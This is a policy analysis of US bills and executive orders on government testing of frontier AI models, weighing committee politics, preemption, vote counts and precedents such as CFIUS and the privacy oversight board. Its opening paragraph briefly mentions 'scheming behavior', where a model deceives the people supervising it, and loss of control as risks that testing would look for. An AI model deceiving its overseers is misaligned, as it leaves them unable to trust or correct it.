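In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing of advanced AI models mandatory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department would have to begin testing within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Some tests would be classified. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", where a model deceives the people supervising it.

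Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require companies to take part in a review before deploying a covered model, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day for violations. This requirement makes it closer to Warner's bill than to the FRONTIER Act, but its minimum fine is ten times Warner's. The Energy Department's laboratories have long experience with nuclear secrets, though the NSA knows more about hacking.

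| | Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Warner (Democrat) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) |
| Coverage | Models with dangerous capabilities | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Models above a computing threshold |
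| Reviewing body | NSA | Private auditors and licensed assessors, overseen by Commerce | Energy Department |
| Power to block release | None | Commerce can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Companies can't deploy a model unless they take part in testing |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day |
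| State law | Testing section doesn't preempt it | July text preempts some of it; Trahan's revision would keep stricter state laws | No known preemption |

Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles instead of a full bill. They include enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review. An audit before each release would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, but auditors would have to work quickly because frontier labs now release models only weeks apart.

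John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have worked together on catastrophic risk. Their earlier 2023 AI bill would have required companies to certify that their highest-risk systems met federal standards. Thune's involvement could matter more than the details because he can win other Republican senators' support.

National Law Review also says the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act might have a chance in the Senate. As its title suggests, it deals with shutting down AI systems, which is different from finding problems before release. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another AI bill in November. Beyer also helps lead the new AI caucus, so its members could help turn the outline into a bill.

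Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer if its AI system harmed them by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. The threat of a lawsuit could encourage developers to test carefully, but the bill wouldn't give the government access to a model before any harm happened.

### Why none of these bills has become law

#### Committee jurisdiction

Warner's bill went to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). He therefore couldn't advance it through the Intelligence Committee, even though the NSA would receive the models. The Commerce Committee postponed its markup on AI, so its members haven't had to take a public position on mandatory access.

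The House has had similar trouble. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They split it up, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act had to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", but hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote on a combined bill in December. The House does not appear to have held that vote by early December, and Keith wrote on 2 December that the states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law.

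A single committee on AI could avoid some of these delays, but the chairs of existing committees would lose power. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint House and Senate committee on AI and ran against Schumer for Democratic leader. Schumer won and hasn't said whether he would support such a committee. Both chambers would also have to decide whether the committee could write bills or only hold hearings. If it could only hold hearings, Warner's bill would still have to go through the Commerce Committee.

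#### The dispute over preemption

Preemption helped Obernolte and Trahan reach a deal but lost them support from other Democrats. Ted Lieu of California and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticized the preemption clause. Two technology trade groups supported the draft.

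In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

Companies reasonably complain about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies need consistent national rules and that differences between states hurt small businesses most. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue that the group assumes would follow from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules in only three areas, so it is weak evidence of the bill's benefits.

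In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That ban offered no federal safety rules in return, so senators who opposed it could still support the narrower preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act.

Trahan's revision would probably win back some Democrats, but she could lose the bill's Republican sponsors, who joined a version that protected developers from stricter state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests instead writing federal rules that match the strongest state laws. States would then have less reason to add their own, and federal law would override a state rule only where the two conflicted. That might satisfy consumer groups, but companies would have to accept the strictest rules nationwide.

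#### White House opposition

The Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety requirements, according to National Law Review. In February, the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill used the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and would have required similar safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without opposition and then died in the Senate. Fiefia still won his June primary for a state Senate seat, with about 70 percent of the vote.

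The letter doesn't prove that Trump would veto the FRONTIER Act. He could object to fifty sets of state rules and still accept one federal set, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has also talked with companies about a self-regulatory organization for AI. It would resemble the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. By giving such a body legal powers, Congress could make safety standards binding without putting a federal agency in charge of every test.

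Public opinion gives Republicans some reason to compromise. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier this year, 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But voters who want more regulation may disagree about mandatory testing, and companies that oppose a bill will lobby against its details.

### The votes needed in the next Congress

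Warner's bill, the FRONTIER Act and the others will expire on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The hardest steps will then be overcoming a filibuster and a veto.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
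| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

The House figures depend on the Louisiana runoffs. Democrats had 259 seats in the 1 December count, before the Minnesota recount, so an override would have needed 31 Republicans. All these figures assume every Democrat supports the bill. If five Democratic senators opposed it because it preempted state laws, for example, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster.

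Four Republican senators is a realistic target. Hawley already supports mandatory testing, and Young has asked the White House to do more about AI-driven cyberattacks. Thune's work with Klobuchar suggests others might join them. But Tillis, who supported Warner's first bill, didn't run for re-election, and the senators who worry about AI may not agree on a single bill.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors in the House. Even if all three were reelected and still supported Trahan's revision, Democrats would need at least 25 more Republicans to override. Sponsors could instead attach a frontier bill to the annual defense bill or a government funding law, which Trump would find harder to veto. But Republican negotiators would then have another chance to remove it, as happened to the NSA test bed in 2024, unless Democrats were willing to hold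 up the whole package.

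## Whether a statute would make frontier model review last

Congress could put frontier model review into law next year if Democrats find enough Republican votes, but that wouldn't guarantee that the review lasts. One executive order on intelligence has stayed in force under six later presidents, while some bodies that Congress created by statute have stopped doing much of their work.

Three kinds of change can end a review, and an arrangement that survives one may not survive the others:

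- **A new president.** The next president may dislike the policy and revoke it. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so the June 2026 order will face this test by then.
- **A change of mind.** The same president can drop the policy openly, or leave the rules in place and ignore them.
- **A loss of staff or money.** The agency may no longer be able to do the work, even if nobody has changed its instructions.

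### What survived of the 2023 order

President Trump revoked the 2023 order less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The unfinished rule that would have made developers report on their largest models ended with it. The rule relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but a president still had to choose to use that statute.

The government kept testing models after Biden's order was revoked. Commerce had announced the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, two days after Biden signed the order. Older statutes let NIST develop measurements and standards with industry, and a law passed in early 2021 directed it to work on AI standards. NIST therefore didn't need the order to test models with willing companies. It had also signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and revoking the order didn't cancel them.

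The new administration probably also had political reasons to keep the institute. Companies wanted a single government office to deal with, and renaming the institute CAISI let Lutnick present it as a break with Biden.

Congress kept funding the center without passing a law to establish it. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but appropriators would still set its funding each year, which would limit how many models it could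 test.

Voluntary testing continued under a president who had revoked the order behind it, but the public can no longer see most of the results because the center stopped publishing its reports.

### Executive Order 12333

President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12333 in December 1981. It assigns work to each intelligence agency, limits how the agencies collect information about Americans, and prohibits assassination.

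The six presidents since Reagan have all kept his order, though few people in 1981 would have had reason to expect it to last. Gerald Ford had signed a similar order in 1976, Jimmy Carter had replaced it in 1978, and Reagan was replacing Carter's. George W. Bush rewrote much of Reagan's order in 2008, mainly to make room for the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress had created in 2004.

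The order has probably lasted because every president needs something like it. It tells the agencies what they may do, and it is the basis for their detailed procedures, which the attorney general approves. Congress has added its own rules. In 2014, for example, it set a general five-year limit on how long agencies can keep certain communications they collect without a court order. A president who revoked the order would have to replace most of it immediately.

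Frontier model review doesn't yet have this advantage. The June 2026 order is six months old, and the NSA could stop testing companies' models without disrupting its other work. The review also depends on private companies, while Reagan's order mostly doesn't. If the NSA and the companies spend several years building their release schedules and security procedures around the review, a later president may find that ending it is more trouble than keeping it.

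Even a long-lived executive order offers little protection if a president changes course. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, described secret opinions in which the Justice Department concluded that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, and doesn't have to issue a new one. On that view, the published text of Executive Order 12333 could stay the same while agencies worked under different rules. Outsiders would find such a change even harder to notice in frontier model review, because they have never seen the framework.

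### The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States

The closest precedent for writing a security review into law is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. This group of agencies, led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign investments in American companies threaten national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, when Americans worried about oil-exporting countries buying up their companies. It could study investments but not stop them, and it met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

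| Year | Measure | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Executive Order 11858 | A committee to monitor foreign investment |
| 1988 | Exon–Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act | Presidential power to block or undo foreign takeovers that threaten national security |
| 2007 | Foreign Investment and National Security Act | A statutory basis for the committee itself, and regular reports to Congress |
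| 2018 | Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act | Power over some minority investments and property deals, compulsory filing for some investments, and filing fees |

The 1988 law made the biggest difference. Notifying the committee was still voluntary, but a company that didn't notify it risked losing the deal later. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state-owned company to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts that it had already bought. The government generally left a deal alone once the committee had cleared it, so companies had a strong reason to notify.

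The June 2026 order offers AI developers no similar bargain. The review is voluntary, and completing it gives a company no assurance that Commerce won't restrict the model a week later. Congress could offer that assurance without making review compulsory, by giving officials a limited power to suspend dangerous models and exempting reviewed models unless new evidence emerged.

Congress passed the 2007 law after a state-owned company from Dubai tried to take over operations at several American ports. Many members had learned of the deal from the news, so they required the committee to notify Congress when it finished a case. The 2018 law, part of the annual defense bill, also dealt with shortages of staff and money. It let the committee charge fees and hire specialists more easily, and it paused the committee's deadlines during government shutdowns.

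These laws have kept the review going under presidents of both parties, but they haven't made its results consistent. In January 2025 Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. Trump allowed it five months later, after the companies accepted conditions. A statute could likewise keep the NSA testing frontier models even if presidents disagreed about which results were alarming.

The precedent also suggests that Congress could start with a modest law and strengthen it later. But compulsory filing came 30 years after the 1988 law. Frontier labs now release new models within weeks of each other, so Congress would need to strengthen a weak AI law much faster.

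### Statutes that stopped working

A president who dislikes a statute can sometimes decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American app stores. The law took effect on 19 January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld it. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while his administration arranged a sale. Three older statutes show less obvious ways a law can fail.

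#### The 2015 cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The law has the same initials as the agency CISA, and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, has accused a colleague of confusing the two.

Congress set the law to expire after ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance. Congress has since extended it through temporary funding laws, most recently until 11 December.

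Members of both parties support a long renewal. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he first wants an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His objection concerns a different government activity, but an expiry date gives any powerful chairman a chance to bargain.

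The House's defense bill would extend the cyber sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations have asked negotiators to keep that provision. Whether it survives therefore depends on the same private talks as the NSA test bed.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from joining in. If a frontier model law lapsed, OpenAI and Anthropic might keep working with testers they already knew, while a new developer might wait to see whether the law's protections would return.

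#### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

Trump signed the statute that created CISA in 2018. The statute is still in force, but the agency lost close to a third of its staff in 2025. Daniel said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds context to only some newly reported software flaws. He attributed both changes to lower "staffing and dollars". These reductions are a problem for the June 2026 order, which gives CISA a role in designing the review and relies on agencies to help companies repair flaws.

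CISA also has to write the rule for a 2022 law that will make hospitals, utilities and other critical businesses report serious cyberattacks. It missed the October 2025 deadline, and the rule has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. More than four years after Congress passed the law, companies still don't have to file those reports. A frontier model law that left its main duties to later rules could stall in the same way.

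Congress can respond through the budget. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, roughly $77 million more than the year before. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the proposal includes over $60 million for hiring and would keep at least ten regional offices open. Such minimums are more useful than a general instruction to protect networks, because Congress can easily check whether an office is open.

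It is less clear whether courts would stop a president from disabling an agency without Congress repealing the law that created it. In February 2026 the full D.C. Circuit heard a case on whether the administration could do this to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through staff cuts and internal orders (Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026)). The bureau employees' union brought that case. If the NSA quietly stopped testing models, AI companies would have little reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show the kind of direct harm courts require.

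#### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to advise the president on privacy in counterterrorism programs. It was part of the White House, and the president could remove its members at will. White House lawyers made extensive changes to the board's first report to Congress, and one member resigned in protest.

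In 2007 Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) an independent agency, gave its members six-year terms subject to Senate confirmation, and deleted the clause that let them serve at the president's pleasure. *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* (Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, 2025) reports that the new board investigated the NSA after Edward Snowden's leaks and found no case in which the agency's mass collection of phone records had prevented a terrorist attack. Congress banned that collection in 2015.

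But the board needs three members to open an investigation or issue a report. Presidents and the Senate took five years to fill the seats after the 2007 law. The board went without enough members for about 20 months from January 2017, and again from the summer of 2021 to February 2022. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, including a chair who was already due to leave, which left one Republican. Staff could continue approved projects, but the board couldn't open or close any, according to The Record.

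Two of the members sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that Trump had removed them unlawfully, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. According to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), their lawyer was still arguing the case last month and told the judges that Congress had shown its intentions by deleting the clause under which members served at the president's pleasure.

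Clearer statutory wording might not keep a future AI regulator independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress can't stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the same reasoning probably applies to other commissions that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue on the government's behalf. It would almost certainly apply to a board that could order companies to submit their models. A board that only published advice might have a better claim to independence, so Congress may have to choose between a reviewer with legal power and one the president can't easily control.

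The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts. But as the privacy board shows, a president who wanted less oversight could then stop the commission's work by removing members. For frontier models, it would be safer to require several members' agreement before the government suspended a model, but let the staff test models and report to Congress without that agreement.

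### The senators' case for a statute

In their August letter, Warner and four Democratic colleagues argued that rigorous and predictable review "requires a statutory framework". They wanted it to be "public, durable, and technically grounded".

The senators' case rests mostly on predictability. A hospital that builds its records system around an American model needs to know the model won't become unavailable overnight, as Anthropic's did in June. If customers can't predict restrictions, they may keep American models out of important systems. Developers might delay releases or move resources away from their most advanced work, and allies might doubt they could rely on American suppliers. The senators thought clear standards would prevent this while still letting officials act quickly against real dangers.

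Recent events are good evidence that the administration's approach to frontier models can change without a new president or a revision to the June order. On 2 June, the White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as Haug Partners notes. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users, then reversed itself within the month.

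However, Commerce probably did this under a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which already gives officials wide discretion. The June episode therefore shows that officials need rules on how they use their powers. A new law that gave them more discretion could make restrictions less predictable. To answer the senators' complaint, Congress would have to require written reasons and a chance to respond, and stop officials from using export controls to avoid those steps.

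Courts have already pushed the foreign investment committee to give companies more chance to defend themselves. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond. A frontier model law could include those rights from the start.

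Some developers also want more than an executive order. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a mandatory evaluation system and wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", according to Haug Partners. OpenAI can afford to comply with rules that might burden a smaller rival, so its support doesn't show that the rules would be good. But its support makes the review more likely to last, because a president who wanted to end it would have to oppose a large company as well as Congress.

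### Objections to codifying the review

#### AI may change faster than the law

Congress wrote the 2015 cyber law before hackers copying chatbots was a concern. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that this makes it hard to report threats specific to AI, according to Bureaucracy Times. Daniel thinks that the law's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

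Congress can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the definitions. The 2018 foreign investment law does this for "critical technologies", which it defines partly by reference to the government's export control lists. When officials add a technology to those lists, the powers of the committee that reviews foreign investments expand without another vote in Congress. A frontier model law could set the general danger in the statute, such as helping people attack power grids, and let NIST change the tests for it each year.

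Congress would need to give NIST explicit power to update the definition. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a developer could challenge an updated definition if the statute only implied that NIST could write one. Companies would also want limits, such as public notice and a delay before a new test applied, so that officials couldn't change the rules during a model's review.

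An expiry date is another way to make Congress revisit an outdated law, but the 2015 cyber law shows the drawback. Expiry dates make more sense for powers that officials might abuse than for protections people rely on. Congress eventually let the surveillance power behind the phone records program expire, which didn't require a president's signature. Repealing a power over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A power to suspend AI models could therefore expire after five years, while the duty to keep companies' secrets continued.

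#### A weak law could block stronger rules

A federal law might require little itself while stopping states from doing more. The American Civil Liberties Union raised this objection to Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would have blocked state rules on how companies develop models but not on how people use them. The group argued that this distinction was less useful than it looked, because a developer can build a problem into a model during training. By the time a state could act, regulating the model's use might be too late, according to Haug Partners' summary of the argument.

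The objection is strongest against a law that replaces state rules with voluntary federal testing. It is much weaker if federal rules only set a minimum, as in Trahan's revised bill. Congress could also add a clause preserving the president's other powers, so that a voluntary program wouldn't undercut a later attempt to require testing.

A weak law could also do political damage, since members might claim they had dealt with AI and move on. The foreign investment laws suggest that Congress would eventually return to the issue, but it mostly strengthened those laws after new deals or threats caused alarm. With AI, the event that prompts Congress to act again might be a serious attack.

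#### Companies may share more when they volunteer

A company that takes part in model review voluntarily can send its engineers to explain a model's odd behavior, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If the law required the company to submit the model, its lawyers might send only what the law demanded and advise the engineers to say little. Testers would then receive more models but understand each one less well.

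Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines have to report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA program, and regulators generally don't use those reports to punish them. A frontier model law could require access to the model and reports of serious incidents, while protecting voluntary reports of smaller problems.

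Even voluntary sharing may need help from Congress. Experts told the Government Accountability Office that uncertainty about legal liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. The NSA can't protect a company from a customer's lawsuit, even if it promises to keep the company's test results confidential.

Voluntary review also lets developers refuse, even if cooperation improves. The developer with the most dangerous model may be the one that does, either because it knows about the problem or because it is desperate to release first. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testers could help but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

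Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler of New York introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the NSA 30 days to review a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That last rule protects companies from slow officials, but it makes the review vulnerable to staff cuts. If a president moved most of the NSA's testers to other work, a company that submitted its model on 1 March could wait 60 days and legally release it untested on 30 April. If models instead stayed on hold until the NSA finished, a president could halt the industry's releases by cutting the same staff. Congress could keep the deadline but require the NSA to tell the intelligence and commerce committees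 each time a model went through untested. This wouldn't supply more testers, but Congress would learn of the shortage within weeks.

### What needs a statute and what doesn't

The administration could do much of what critics want from the current review on its own. Other improvements would need an act of Congress, unless an older law already provides the power.

| Measure | Does it need a new statute? |
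|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by the NSA or CAISI | No. Both already do it |
| Publishing the framework and the number of models tested | No. The White House can decide to do this |
| Telling a company why officials want to restrict its model | No, but officials could stop unless a law or court required it |
| Making every developer of a frontier model provide access | Yes |
| Fines for releasing a model without review | Yes |
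| Protecting companies from lawsuits over what they share | Yes |
| Reports to Congress that a later president can't cancel by order | Yes |
| Enough staff to test every model | A statute can authorize them, but Congress has to fund them every year |

Voluntary testing may not need a statute, but it could benefit from one. A law that required the NSA to offer testing and report the results to Congress would bind the next president as well as this one. The existing law on the NSA's AI Security Center doesn't go that far, since the agency can close the center starting in late 2027. Congress could remove that option without deciding whether companies should have to submit their models.
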